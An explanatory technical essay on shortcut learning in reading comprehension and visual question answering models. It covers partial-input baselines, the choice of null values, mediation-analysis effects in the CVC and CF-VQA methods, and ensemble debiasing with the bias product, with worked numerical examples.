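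The verb is essential to the question once the paragraph also contains the AddVerb sentence about Chicago. In the original paragraph it may be redundant, so a model that uses the verb and a model that ignores it would give the same answer, and the F1 score with the verb blanked can't be used to distinguish them. Giving people the reduced questions could help measure how much of the score reflects redundancy. If they also answered most of them correctly, the model's score of 55.1 would be much weaker evidence that it ignores the verb.

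Some evidence suggests that redundancy is common in reading datasets. In *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets*, Sugawara and Inui (2019) removed information from the passages in ten datasets, including RACE and the second version of SQuAD. A strong baseline model kept on average 89.2% of its original score when given only the content words, and 78.5% when the words in each sentence were shuffled. They conclude that most of the questions the model already answered correctly do not necessarily require grammar or complex reasoning. On this view, the problem lies partly in the questions, and a model that ignores word order when answering them is not making a mistake.

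In the SQuAD results, E and V also partly make up for each other. Removing E lowers F1 by 28.7 points and removing V lowers it by 33.0, but removing both lowers it by 72.8, more than the two losses added together. Removing the nouns does less damage when the model can still use the verbs to locate the right sentence. Surprisingly, removing V lowers F1 more than removing all the names and numbers, but V also contains the question words, and without them the model has to guess what type of answer is needed.

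### Inputs unlike anything in training

If a model is trained only on complete examples, an input with no question is unlike anything in its training data. When performance drops after a removal, we can't tell whether the model needed the missing information or handled the unfamiliar input badly. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) discuss this problem in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, for methods that explain a prediction by removing words and recording how the model's confidence changes. They credit the most concrete earlier version of the objection to Hooker and colleagues.

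Hase and colleagues don't think this is quite right. They argue that the cause of the change is clear for one trained model, because the researchers replaced part of its input and its output changed. A model trained on such inputs would be a different model. Their own objection is that the training data did not determine the model's output for a blank, so that output depends on things like the random starting values of its parameters. Suppose BERT learns to rate single words as positive or negative, and researchers then replace the word with a special mask symbol. BERT's output for the mask can't reflect anything in the ratings it learned from, because the mask was never rated.

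This objection applies more to low scores than to high ones. There is no particular reason why arbitrary behaviour on unusual inputs would favour the correct answer. So when BERT gets 57.1% on DREAM without the question, the passage and options must carry a lot of information about the answer, and BERT must be able to use it. A score near the guessing rate is harder to interpret. The remaining inputs may contain no information about the answer, or they may contain some that the network can't use when an input is missing. The 24.2% on MCTest without the passage probably reflects the first case, because Yu and colleagues had trouble training a branch on the question and options, which suggests there was little to learn from them.

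How researchers remove the words also matters. They may delete them, replace their numerical representations with zeros, use a mask symbol, stop the network from attending to them, or average its predictions over plausible substitutes. Hase and colleagues find that some of these methods produce less familiar inputs for a model than others, but that changing the training helps much more than choosing a different method. They add a second copy of each example to every training batch, with the same label but only 5% to 50% of the words. Test accuracy falls by only 0.7 points on average across six datasets, and the models become much more robust to removed words.

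This remedy is sensible for producing explanations, but it would be bad for the robust branch of a debiased model. It trains the model to guess the label from fragments of the input, which is how models learn shortcuts. CVC and CF-VQA avoid the problem by confining this kind of training to a separate branch.

Yu and colleagues also run a test that doesn't blank any input. They replace two wrong options with correct answers to other questions about the same passage. A model that ignores the question then has three true answers to choose from, so it should get about a third of the questions right at best. BERT gets 59.4% on MCTest, 50.1% on RACE and 39.2% on DREAM. The order is the same as in the blanking experiment, where removing the question lowered accuracy most on MCTest and least on DREAM. So blanking probably isn't badly misleading here, and the model trained on DREAM does make little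 use of the question.

Even the use it does make may be shallow. A model can sometimes reject a borrowed answer without using the passage, for example when the answer is a place but the question is a "who" question. If BERT does this, part of its margin over one third comes from the direct path that CVC leaves out.

### Shortcuts that partial-input models miss

In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, which predates CVC, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) ran partial-input baselines on five reading benchmarks. For passage-only models, they paired each passage with a random question. For question-only models, they replaced the passage, where necessary, with gibberish that contained the candidate answers in random places. Replacing the missing input instead of leaving it blank keeps the network and its input format the same.

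On many of the benchmarks, models could often answer correctly with an input muted. On 14 of the 20 tasks in bAbI, a collection of short computer-generated stories, a model given only the passage got more than half the answers right. In the Children's Book Test, the model reads twenty sentences from a story and fills in a word missing from the next one. For missing verbs, one network scored 55.7% with the incomplete sentence alone and 52.5% with the story as well. I hesitate to call that a shortcut, because the rest of a sentence often determines which verb fits. The more natural complaint is that the question doesn't test reading of the story.

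SQuAD looked much better. F1 was 79.1 with complete inputs, 14.8 with only the passage and 4.0 with only the question, and Kaushik and Lipton called the dataset unusually carefully designed. The passage-only score is close to the 12.4 that BERT gets with the question blanked, although the networks differ. But a year earlier, Jia and Liang had shown that adding a single sentence could mislead SQuAD models. Those models take a shortcut by matching words in the question with words in the passage, which requires both inputs, so the scores with one input muted don't measure it.

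Feng and colleagues object to treating such low scores as proof that a dataset is sound. They build an artificial version of a natural language inference dataset in which a code word in the premise (the first sentence) and another in the hypothesis (the second) together give away the label:

| Premise code | Hypothesis code B | Hypothesis code D | Hypothesis code F |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
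| C | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| E | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Each code word occurs once with each label. In the most extreme version, where the nine combinations make up the whole dataset, a model that receives only one of the two words can do no better than guess, while a model that receives both can look up every correct answer without understanding any language.

Real data contain milder cases. Feng and colleagues trained a BERT model on only the hypotheses from SNLI, a dataset in which crowdworkers wrote hypotheses to go with image captions, and got 70.1% accuracy. Adding the last noun of the premise raised accuracy to 74.6%, which solved 15% of the examples that had been too hard for the hypothesis-only model. In one of these, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying", the added word is "camera", and the correct label is contradiction. The training examples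 that the model represents most similarly are about children smiling at cameras. A person who saw only the hypothesis and the word "camera" could not conclude that the boy wasn't crying.

The same limit applies to the muting experiments on BERT. The rule that uses the question to find a similar sentence, and that sentence to choose an option, fails if we blank any of the three inputs, and so does genuine reasoning. Muting single inputs can therefore only find shortcuts that work without at least one of them.

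### Shortcuts that a model could take but doesn't

Partial-input baselines can also make a model look worse than it is. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) compare the situation to a person learning a task from examples that allow cheating. A person who gets all the relevant context may still learn the task properly, even though they would have to cheat without it.

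To test this, they took SNLI examples that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-based model had labelled correctly, and rewrote each premise so that the correct label changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. For example, the hypothesis that a girl is riding her ox in a desert changes from a contradiction to an entailment when the setting in the premise changes from a green field to the Sahara. A model that relied only on the hypothesis would still predict the old label, which is now wrong.

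A RoBERTa model trained on complete examples averaged 73% on the 300 edited SNLI examples, so it clearly uses the premise. The paper's title is still somewhat too optimistic, because the same model scored 91% on the ordinary test set and only 42% on the edits that turned a neutral pair into an entailment. Srikanth and Rudinger acknowledge that artifacts in the data do produce models with exploitable behaviour. They recommend treating a strong partial-input baseline as a warning that a model might be ignoring part of its input, which then needs a separate test.

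Editing examples by hand is slow, so Elazar and colleagues automate the test by swapping text between examples. They take an inference example that the model has labelled as entailment or contradiction, replace its premise with one from another example chosen at random, and count how often the model changes its answer. The two sentences are now unrelated, so the correct label is nearly always neutral. For reading comprehension, they use datasets with unanswerable questions, where the correct response after the passage is swapped is that there is no answer. The swapped inputs are complete and consist of ordinary text, though the combination is still unusual.

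A strong partial-input baseline goes with models that neglect part of their input on MNLI, but not on the reading datasets. On the reading datasets, partial-input models beat always guessing the most common label by 32 to 71 points, yet models trained on complete inputs changed their answer after more than 95% of the swaps. On MNLI, where the hypothesis alone also predicts the label well, models trained on complete inputs did so after only 47% to 82% of the swaps.

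For VQA v2, Elazar and colleagues swapped either the image or the question. The vision-and-language model BLIP changed its answer after 65.1% of the image swaps and 89.6% of the question swaps, and a second model, ViLT, gave almost the same figures. By this measure, both models are more sensitive to the question than to the image, although Elazar and colleagues describe the result as more attention to images than to text. The gap is somewhat smaller than it looks, because some image swaps leave the right answer unchanged. This happened in 4 of the 25 image swaps that they checked by hand, typically because the answer to a yes/no question was "no" for both pictures. A model that used the image perfectly would therefore change its answer after about 84% of image swaps.

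Swapping has its own weakness, as Elazar and colleagues acknowledge. It would not catch a model that relies on shared words, because a random premise rarely shares many words with the hypothesis, so the model would change its answer and pass. Word matching between passage and options is the main shortcut that CVC tries to remove, so swapping passages would be a poor test for it. Swapping questions would be more useful, since a model that only matches passage and options would keep its answer.

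### The choice of null value

CF-VQA uses the third operation and overwrites the outputs of its branches. Niu and colleagues point out that a neural network can't process an input that isn't there. They therefore assume that a branch without its input would guess, giving every answer the same score $c$. The branch that combines image and question, for instance, has the output

$$Z_k = \begin{cases} F_{VQ}(v, q) & \text{if the image } v \text{ and the question } q \text{ are both present} \\ c & \text{if either is absent} \end{cases}$$

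Similarly, in CVC, Yu and colleagues define the muted output of the robust branch as what it computes from null inputs, but they use a constant in the calculation. The size of the constant can affect the result after it passes through a fusion function, so Niu and colleagues learn the constant during training.

They give two reasons for equal scores. People who know nothing about a question, not even its type or topic, would make a wild guess, and equal scores give what they call a safe estimate of the question's direct effect. They compare equal scores with null scores that follow how often each answer occurs in the training set, and with a separate null score for each answer that the network learns without constraint. They ran the comparison with two fusion functions: SUM, which adds the scores of the branches, and Harmonic, which squeezes each score into the range from 0 to 1 and then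 multiplies them.

| Null value | SUM: all questions (%) | SUM: yes/no (%) | Harmonic: all questions (%) | Harmonic: yes/no (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same score for every answer | 55.05 | 90.61 | 51.27 | 77.80 |
| Training-set frequencies | 38.06 | 41.43 | 46.29 | 61.88 |
| Learned separately for each answer | 27.52 | 28.00 | 31.27 | 29.69 |

These are accuracies on VQA-CP v2, where the base network without debiasing scores 38.46%. With SUM, using training frequencies instead of equal scores cancels the method's entire benefit. Harmonic is less sensitive, and with training frequencies it still beats the base network. Most of the difference between equal scores and frequencies comes from yes/no questions. On questions about numbers, the separately learned values are by far the best, at 37.88% against 21.50% for equal scores with SUM, so no null value is best on every type of question.

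An effect is a difference between two states. In medicine both states can usually occur, since a patient either takes the drug or doesn't. A VQA network has no natural state of having received no input, so the researchers have to invent one by choosing a null value. Choosing a different value defines a different effect rather than giving a better or worse estimate of the same one, and on this benchmark the choice can change accuracy by 17 or even 27 points.

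Training frequencies seem the more natural choice for describing what the model would do without any information. A network that had to predict answers with no input would learn those frequencies, because they minimise its training loss. Equal scores describe a guesser who has never seen the dataset. Niu and colleagues support equal scores mainly with accuracy on VQA-CP v2, where the most common training answers are nearly always wrong. That accuracy is a good reason to use equal scores on this benchmark, but it is weak evidence that they correctly measure the direct effect of the question, because nobody has an independent measurement to compare them with.

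A better argument for equal scores comes from the term that CF-VQA subtracts. If the muted branches give every answer the same score, any preference in that term must come from the question branch. With training frequencies, the term would also include each answer's general popularity, which doesn't depend on the question. Equal scores therefore isolate the question branch fairly well. But that branch was trained without images, so what it learned to predict from the question alone may differ from what the question contributes in the branch that receives both the question and the image.

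## Separating the shortcut effect from the reasoning effect by subtraction

CVC and CF-VQA answer a question by computing a trained network's scores with different parts muted and subtracting one set of scores from another. The parts muted each time determine what the difference measures. The terms for these differences come from mediation analysis, the branch of causal inference that divides an effect among its causal paths.

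### Four effects and two decompositions

Let $x$ stand for all the inputs of an example and $x^*$ for their muted versions. The mediator has the value $m$ when it receives $x$ and $m^*$ when it receives $x^*$. Write $Y(x, m)$ for the score of one answer when the direct paths carry $x$ and the mediator has the value $m$. We can mute the direct paths, the mediator, both or neither, which gives four scores:

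| | Mediator muted | Mediator active |
|---|---|---|
| Direct paths muted | $Y(x^*, m^*)$ | $Y(x^*, m)$ |
| Direct paths active | $Y(x, m^*)$ | $Y(x, m)$ |

The total effect (TE) is the difference between the score with everything active and the score with everything muted. We can divide it into two steps. If we activate the direct paths first and the mediator second, the steps are the natural direct effect (NDE) and the total indirect effect (TIE):

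$$\mathrm{TE} = \underbrace{Y(x, m^*) - Y(x^*, m^*)}_{\mathrm{NDE}} + \underbrace{Y(x, m) - Y(x, m^*)}_{\mathrm{TIE}}$$

If we activate the mediator first, the steps are the natural indirect effect (NIE) and the total direct effect (TDE):

$$\mathrm{TE} = \underbrace{Y(x^*, m) - Y(x^*, m^*)}_{\mathrm{NIE}} + \underbrace{Y(x, m) - Y(x^*, m)}_{\mathrm{TDE}}$$

TIE and NIE both measure what the mediator adds, but TIE measures it with the shortcut active and NIE with the shortcut muted.

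The names of these effects vary between fields, so comparing formulas is safer than comparing names. *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* (Nabi and Benkeser, 2026) calls the NIE the "pure" natural indirect effect and the TIE the "total" natural indirect effect. *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (Andrews and Didelez, 2020) uses "natural indirect effect" for the quantity that CF-VQA calls TIE.

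The invented patient's recovery score was $5 + 3B - D + U_R$, with $U_R = 1$. That gives 6 with neither the drug nor the drop in blood pressure, 5 with the drug alone, 9 with the drop alone and 8 with both. The drop adds 3 points with or without the drug, so TIE and NIE are both 3.

The NIE and the TIE can also be very different. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example by Pearl and Mackenzie, in which a drug activates a protein and the two attack the disease together, but neither does anything alone. If recovery counts as 1, $Y(x, m)$ is 1 and the other three scores are 0. The NDE and the NIE are both 0, while the TE and the TIE are both 1.

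Subtracting the formula for NIE from the formula for TIE gives

$$\mathrm{TIE} - \mathrm{NIE} = Y(x, m) - Y(x, m^*) - Y(x^*, m) + Y(x^*, m^*)$$

This quantity is the mediated interaction in VanderWeele's four-part division of the total effect, which *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* sets out. It is zero if the score is a sum $f(x) + g(m)$, because the $f$ terms cancel and both effects equal $g(m) - g(m^*)$. Whether the shortcut is active or muted therefore makes no difference when the fusion function is additive. A method only needs to rank the options to choose an answer, so TIE and NIE also lead to the same choice whenever the interaction is the same for every option.

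### The two CVC rules

Yu and colleagues fuse the branches by multiplying their probabilities. The fused score for option $i$ is $p^r_i \, p^s_i$, where $p^r_i$ is the probability from the robust branch and $p^s_i$ is the probability from the shortcut branch. A muted branch gives every option the same constant, $c$ for the robust branch and $c'$ for the shortcut branch.

CVC-IV, where IV stands for "input variables", mutes the direct paths in both terms of the subtraction:

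$$\text{CVC-IV}_i = p^r_i \, c' - c \, c' = c' \, (p^r_i - c)$$

This is the NIE. Since $c$ and $c'$ are the same for all options and $c'$ is positive, the option with the highest score is the one the robust branch ranks first. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that CVC-IV is equivalent to using the robust branch alone.

CVC-MV, where MV stands for "mediator variable", leaves the shortcut active and subtracts the prediction with the reasoning R muted:

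$$\text{CVC-MV}_i = p^r_i \, p^s_i - c \, p^s_i = (p^r_i - c) \, p^s_i$$

With several shortcut branches, each rule adds up one such term per branch.

Yu and colleagues call the result of CVC-MV a controlled indirect effect and cite Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects*. That paper defines a controlled direct effect, measured by holding the mediator at a chosen level, such as one aspirin a day for every patient. But Pearl writes that indirect effects have no equivalent, because no variable lies on the direct arrow, so holding variables constant can't block that arrow. The formula for CVC-MV is the same as the formula for the TIE. Pearl's paper doesn't name this quantity but includes it as the negative of the NIE for the reverse change, from $x$ to $x^*$.

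The TIE differs from the NIE only because Yu and colleagues subtract products. If they took logarithms first, the fused score would be $\log p^r_i + \log p^s_i$. Subtracting the score with R muted would then leave $\log p^r_i - \log c$, and CVC-MV would always choose the same option as CVC-IV. They train their network with the product itself as the score, so the product is a natural scale, but the causal graph is compatible with either scale.

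### A worked example

Suppose a question has three options, A, B and C. The robust branch gives them probabilities of 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15. The shortcut branch gives them 0.20, 0.70 and 0.10, perhaps because B repeats a phrase from the passage.

The fused scores are 0.45 × 0.2 = 0.09 for A, 0.40 × 0.7 = 0.28 for B, and 0.15 × 0.1 = 0.015 for C. The plain product picks B because the shortcut outweighs the robust branch's slight preference for A. CVC-IV ignores the shortcut probabilities and picks A. The choice of CVC-MV depends on $c$:

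| $c$ | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.090 | 0.280 | 0.015 | B |
| 1/3 | 0.023 | 0.047 | −0.018 | B |
| 0.5 | −0.010 | −0.070 | −0.035 | A |
| 0.8 | −0.070 | −0.280 | −0.065 | C |

A and B score the same when $0.09 - 0.2c = 0.28 - 0.7c$, which gives $c = 0.38$. A and C score the same when $0.09 - 0.2c = 0.015 - 0.1c$, which gives $c = 0.75$. CVC-MV therefore picks B when $c$ is below 0.38, A when it is between 0.38 and 0.75, and C when it is above 0.75.

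A high shortcut probability raises an option's score if the option's robust probability is above the constant $c$ and lowers it if the robust probability is below $c$. Once $c$ exceeds 0.45, shortcut support counts against all three options. At $c = 0.8$, the penalty is so large that CVC-MV picks C, the option to which both branches give the lowest probability. This is over-correction, because the method now avoids whatever the shortcut favours, even if the alternative has little other support.

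The obvious value for a muted robust branch is 1/3, since a guess among three options would give each that probability. In this example, 1/3 is too low to change the answer from B. In practice, $c$ is therefore better understood as a setting for how strongly to correct than as a description of what the network does without input. The probabilities also don't determine which answer is right. If word matching works on this question, as it does on many, the answer is B, so the plain product and CVC-MV with $c$ below 0.38 get it right and CVC-IV gets it wrong.

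### The CF-VQA rule

Niu and colleagues have three branches. The question branch gives an answer the score $z_q$, the image branch gives it $z_v$, and the joint branch, which stands for the mediator K, gives it $z_k$. With a fusion function $h$ and the same null score $c$ for every muted branch, the rule is

$$\mathrm{TIE} = h(z_q, z_v, z_k) - h(z_q, c, c)$$

The subtracted term mutes both the image branch and the joint branch. A strict TIE would keep the image's direct path active in both terms, and so would subtract $h(z_q, z_v, c)$. Niu and colleagues instead subtract only the question's direct effect from the total effect of question and image together, so any shortcut from the image alone stays in the final score.

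Vosoughi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling Cross Modality Bias in Visual Question Answering*, state the strict version because they also want to remove image shortcuts. But the formula they later give for prediction is the same as CF-VQA's. They report 60.26% on VQA-CP v2, against 55.05% for CF-VQA with the same base network, and most of the improvement is on questions about numbers. They also changed the fusion function, so the improvement can't be credited to muting K alone.

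CF-VQA's SUM fusion is not quite additive. With $\sigma(t) = 1/(1 + e^{-t})$, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, the function is

$$h(z_q, z_v, z_k) = \log \sigma(z_q + z_v + z_k)$$

If Niu and colleagues had used the plain sum, $z_q$ would cancel and the TIE would be $z_v + z_k - 2c$. Applying $\log \sigma$ to the sum makes the branches interact, because $\log \sigma$ rises almost linearly for very negative inputs and flattens out just below zero for large positive ones. An answer that the question already favours scores close to this upper limit, so the image and the joint branch can raise its score only a little.

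The derivative of the TIE with respect to $z_q$ is $\sigma(z_q + 2c) - \sigma(z_q + z_v + z_k)$, which is negative whenever $z_v + z_k$ is greater than $2c$. When the other branches support an answer this strongly, more support from the question lowers its final score. In CVC-MV, more support from the question raises the score of options whose robust probability is above $c$. Both rules have the form of a TIE, but their different fusion functions lead to these opposite effects. On VQA-CP v2, where the most common training answers are nearly always wrong, penalising the answers that the question suggests should raise accuracy whether or not it isolates reasoning.

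Harmonic, the other fusion function, uses the product $Z = \sigma(z_q)\,\sigma(z_v)\,\sigma(z_k)$ and computes $\log\big(Z/(1+Z)\big)$. Write $w$ for $\sigma(z_v)\,\sigma(z_k)$ and $k$ for $\sigma(c)^2$. The TIE is then

$$\log \frac{w}{k} + \log \frac{1 + k\,\sigma(z_q)}{1 + w\,\sigma(z_q)}$$

The question branch appears only in the last fraction, which always lies between 1/2 and 2. The question branch can therefore change only close decisions, whatever the value of $c$, and the image and joint branches determine the rest. This fits the results on VQA-CP v2, where subtraction raised overall accuracy over the joint branch alone by about 2 points with Harmonic and by 6 to 7 points with SUM, on all three base networks.

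### How the constant is set

For CVC-MV, Yu and colleagues train a small network, the c-adaptor, to choose $c$ for each example. Its inputs are the probabilities from the robust and shortcut branches and the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them, which measures how much the two distributions differ. After training the branches, they train the c-adaptor with cross-entropy loss on the CVC-MV scores.

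The c-adaptor helps a little. On the three altered SQuAD sets, F1 averages 56.5 with one tuned constant for all examples, 57.4 with the c-adaptor and 58.0 with CVC-IV, which doesn't require choosing $c$. On the altered MCTest sets, the average accuracies are 54.7%, 55.6% and 56.0%, in the same order.

Yu and colleagues suggest that CVC-MV often does worse than CVC-IV on altered questions because the c-adaptor learns from ordinary training data. This is plausible because the shortcut usually works on those data, so training favours values of $c$ that keep its effect. To test this, they added altered examples to the MCTest training data. With all four kinds added, CVC-MV beat a BERT model trained on the same data by 4.0 points on average, compared with 2.0 for CVC-IV. But with one kind added at a time, CVC-MV did better than CVC-IV in only one of the four cases, so the support is mixed.

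The c-adaptor also weakens the causal interpretation. The muted value of R is meant to be what R would be without any input, so it should not depend on the passage, the question or the options. However, the c-adaptor computes $c$ from the branches' predictions for those inputs. This gives no option an advantage within an example, but it changes how much the shortcut counts from one example to the next. CVC-MV is therefore a learned rule for combining two predictions and is only loosely connected to the TIE.

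CF-VQA learns one constant for the whole dataset. Niu and colleagues assume that the two terms of the subtraction should be about equally sharp, meaning that they should concentrate their probability on a few answers to a similar degree. They apply softmax to both terms and adjust $c$, and nothing else, to minimise

$$-\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|} \sum_{a} p(a \mid q, v, k) \, \log p(a \mid q, v^*, k^*)$$

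where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of answers. They describe this as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of the difference between two distributions. As written it is a cross-entropy, but the two differ only by a term that doesn't depend on $c$, so the best $c$ is the same.

In an invented example, a network is asked "What color are the bananas?" about a picture of yellow bananas and a picture of green ones. The question branch gives "yellow" a score of 3 and "green" a score of 0. The joint branch gives 2 to the color in the picture and 0 to the other, and the image branch gives 0 to both. With SUM fusion and no subtraction, the network answers "yellow" for both pictures, because even for the green bananas "yellow" totals 3 and "green" totals 2.

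| | Answer for green bananas | Answer for yellow bananas |
|---|---|---|
| No subtraction | yellow | yellow |
| $c$ below about −0.05 | green | green |
| $c$ between about −0.05 and 1.2 | green | yellow |
| $c$ above about 1.2 | yellow | yellow |

If four fifths of the training pictures show yellow bananas, the KL fit gives a $c$ of about 0.1, which is in the range where both answers are right. The subtracted term depends on the question but not on the picture, so at best it can match the average prediction over all pictures that go with the question. Subtraction then leaves the difference between this picture's prediction and that average. That difference is worth keeping, but CF-VQA has to use one $c$ for every question, so it can't match each question's average. A closer match isn't always better, because if the two terms gave identical probabilities for an example, their scores would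 differ only by a constant, and the subtraction would leave all answers tied.

Niu and colleagues argue that $c$ must be fitted because the subtraction stops removing bias if $c$ is very high or very low. With SUM, they are right about high values, because as $c$ grows, the subtracted term $\log \sigma(z_q + 2c)$ approaches zero for every answer and leaves the fused prediction unchanged.

Their argument that the bias remains at low values of $c$ is mistaken, and the danger there is over-correction. They observe that the subtracted term goes to minus infinity for every answer and replace it with a single very negative constant. But for very negative $t$, $\log \sigma(t)$ is almost equal to $t$, so the term approaches $z_q + 2c$. Only $z_q$ differs between answers, so the subtraction removes the question's preference at full strength. In the banana example, a very low $c$ produces "green" even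 for yellow bananas, although the question branch and the joint branch both favour "yellow". With Harmonic, neither extreme restores the bias, because the question's contribution is limited for every $c$.

The fit also doesn't work for every fusion function. Niu and colleagues tried it on Learned-Mixin, an ensemble method from Clark and colleagues, where the learned constant is a weight instead of a score. The fit failed to find a good value, although their test-set results show that the right one would have raised accuracy by more than eight points.

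### What natural effects require in medicine

The mixed score $Y(x, m^*)$ is the difficult quantity in a study of patients. In Pearl's aspirin example, it depends on how much aspirin a treated patient would have taken without the drug, which researchers can't learn while the patient is taking the drug.

Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, show that a randomised trial can't separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions, even if every participant spends time both with and without the treatment. Suppose the treatment is a drug that changes how much aspirin a patient takes. The trial would show the patient's aspirin intake with and without the drug, but the patient would never take the drug together with the amount of aspirin they take without it.

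An effect is identified if the available data and the stated assumptions determine its value. Pearl shows that the average natural direct effect is identified from experiments if, among people with the same background characteristics, the outcome at a given level of treatment and mediator is independent of the level the mediator would have had without treatment:

$$Y(x, m) \perp M(x^*) \quad \text{for all } m$$

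This is the cross-world independence assumption. The outcome belongs to a world where the patient gets the treatment, and the mediator to a world where the same patient doesn't. In the simplest case, with no confounding between treatment, mediator and outcome, the missing average is then

$$E\big[Y(x, M(x^*))\big] = \sum_m E[Y \mid x, m] \, P(m \mid x^*)$$

Researchers take the average outcome of treated patients at each level of the mediator, then weight these averages by how common each level is among untreated patients.

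Randomising the treatment or the mediator does not guarantee cross-world independence. Andrews and Didelez illustrate this with a hypothetical gene. They suppose that knee surgery improves quality of life partly by increasing walking speed. The gene damages natural knee joints, so it slows people who have not had surgery. In people who have had surgery, it causes worse scars, which lower quality of life. The gene doesn't confound the relation between speed and quality of life within either group, because it affects quality of life only through speed in patients without surgery and doesn't affect speed in patients with it. But the mixed score combines quality of life after surgery with walking speed without surgery, and the gene affects both.

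Pearl derives the cross-world independence assumption from a structural causal model in which the unexplained $U$ terms are independent. Robins uses a weaker model without assumptions linking variables from different worlds, under which the natural effects are not identified. Andrews and Didelez recommend that researchers justify cross-world independence separately from their other assumptions, or report the whole range of effects compatible with the data.

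Nabi and Benkeser describe another response, "separable" effects, in which researchers divide the treatment into one component that acts only through the mediator and another that acts only outside it. Researchers can then give one component without the other, so an experiment could produce the mixed outcome. In medicine, it is often hard to say what these components would be.

### Why a network is easier, and what remains open

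A network with separate branches already has this division. Niu and colleagues can give the question to the question branch, withhold it from the joint branch, and compute the fused score. Because they can rerun the network on the same example, they need no cross-world assumption and get the effect for each example, not just an average.

The subtraction gives the effect of a branch on the output of a network that the researchers designed. It doesn't show whether the question branch corresponds to the annotators' habits, or the joint branch to reasoning about the picture. Suppose that in the three-option example the robust branch had learned the same word matching as the shortcut branch and also gave the options 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. CVC-IV would then pick B, and CVC-MV would pick B for every $c$ below 0.8. The NIE would still be computed correctly, but it would measure word matching.

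Accuracy on the fused prediction also can't determine which part of a network's behaviour is direct and which is mediated. With SUM fusion, we could move any score that depends only on the question from $z_q$ to $z_k$ without changing the sum or the loss on the fused prediction for any example. But the TIE would change, because the term it subtracts contains $z_q$ but not $z_k$.

CF-VQA limits this freedom by also training the question branch to predict the answer by itself, which amounts to defining the question's direct effect as the best guess from the question alone. That guess still mixes shortcuts with the legitimate narrowing of possible answers, and the joint branch can still learn the same shortcuts. Separating the two effects here depends on how the branches are trained, whereas in medicine it requires an assumption about patients.

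## Ensemble debiasing: training a model against a shortcut branch

CVC and CF-VQA can separate a shortcut from reasoning only if the two end up in different branches. They take their training method for this from ensemble debiasing. Clark and colleagues first train the shortcut model and freeze it, then train the robust model on the combined prediction of both. They use only the robust model at test time.

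The shortcut model can be any predictor that captures the suspected shortcut. For VQA-CP, it receives only the question type. For Adversarial SQuAD, it scores each sentence of the passage by the question words it contains, giving rare words more weight. Muting an input can't isolate this kind of word matching, but ensemble debiasing can target it because the shortcut model is built to do it.

### One question the shortcut gets right and one it gets wrong

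The simplest way to combine the two models is the bias product. It multiplies their probabilities for each answer and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

$$\hat p_i = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\log p^r_i + \log p^s_i\big)$$

Here $p^r_i$ comes from the robust branch and $p^s_i$ from the shortcut branch. Suppose a question has three options, and the shortcut branch gives A a probability of 0.8 because A shares the most words with the passage. B and C get 0.1 each. The robust branch has learned nothing yet and gives each option 1/3, so the combined probabilities are also 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1.

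A training step raises the correct option's score in proportion to 1 minus its probability, and lowers every other option's score in proportion to that option's probability.

| | A is correct | B is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, robust branch alone | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Loss, bias product | 0.22 | 2.30 |
| Rise in the correct option's score, robust branch alone | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Rise in the correct option's score, bias product | 0.20 | 0.90 |

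If A is correct in eight of ten such questions, and B and C in one each, ordinary training raises A's score by 0.67 eight times and lowers it by 0.33 twice, a net rise of 4.67. The robust branch so learns to favour the option with the most matching words. With the bias product, training raises A's score by 0.2 eight times and lowers it by 0.8 twice, a net change of zero. The shortcut branch already accounts for how often A is right, so the robust branch can't lower the loss by learning the same pattern.

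He, Zha and Wang (2019) work out the two extremes in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*. If the shortcut branch gives the right answer a probability of 1, the robust branch learns nothing from the example. If the shortcut branch gives every answer the same probability, the robust branch learns from the example as it would without the shortcut branch.

The robust branch therefore learns little from the eight questions where the shortcut works, although it could also learn to reason from them. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that this reduces the effective training data. They would prefer a method that makes the model solve those questions without the shortcut, but they suspect such a method would have to control how the model solves each example.

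### The derivation of the bias product

Clark and colleagues also justify the product with probability theory. Let $y$ be the label, $b$ the features that the shortcut uses, and $g$ everything else in the input. Bayes' rule, with $g$ held fixed throughout, gives

$$p(y \mid b, g) \;\propto\; p(y \mid g)\; p(b \mid y, g)$$

The next step assumes that $b$ and $g$ are independent once the label is known, so that $g$ drops out of the last factor:

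$$p(y \mid g)\; p(b \mid y, g) \;=\; p(y \mid g)\; p(b \mid y)$$

A second use of Bayes' rule turns $p(b \mid y)$ around:

$$p(y \mid b, g) \;\propto\; p(y \mid g)\; \frac{p(y \mid b)}{p(y)}$$

The shortcut branch estimates $p(y \mid b)$. Estimating $p(y \mid g)$ directly is usually impossible because the shortcut features can rarely be removed from the input. Clark and colleagues instead train the product to predict the label and hope that the robust branch learns to estimate $p(y \mid g)$.

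They leave out the factor $p(y)$, the frequency of each label, because the labels are about equally common on MNLI, and on VQA they want the model to ignore how common each answer is. Without that factor, the robust branch tends towards $p(y \mid g)/p(y)$, which reflects the evidence in $g$ as if all labels were equally common.

The independence assumption corresponds to a causal graph with two arrows, from the label to the shortcut features and from the label to the rest:

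$$b \leftarrow y \rightarrow g$$

The arrows in the CVC graph point the other way. The passage and the options have direct arrows to the answer, and so does the reasoning R:

$$P, O \rightarrow A \leftarrow R$$

Two causes of the same outcome usually become dependent once the outcome is known. If a model answers that Anna went to Leeds to visit her aunt, and word matching favoured another option, then its reasoning must have favoured the aunt. R also depends on the passage and the options, which is another reason for dependence. So the CVC graph doesn't support the assumption behind the bias product, although Yu and colleagues describe ensemble methods as implementations of their causal framework.

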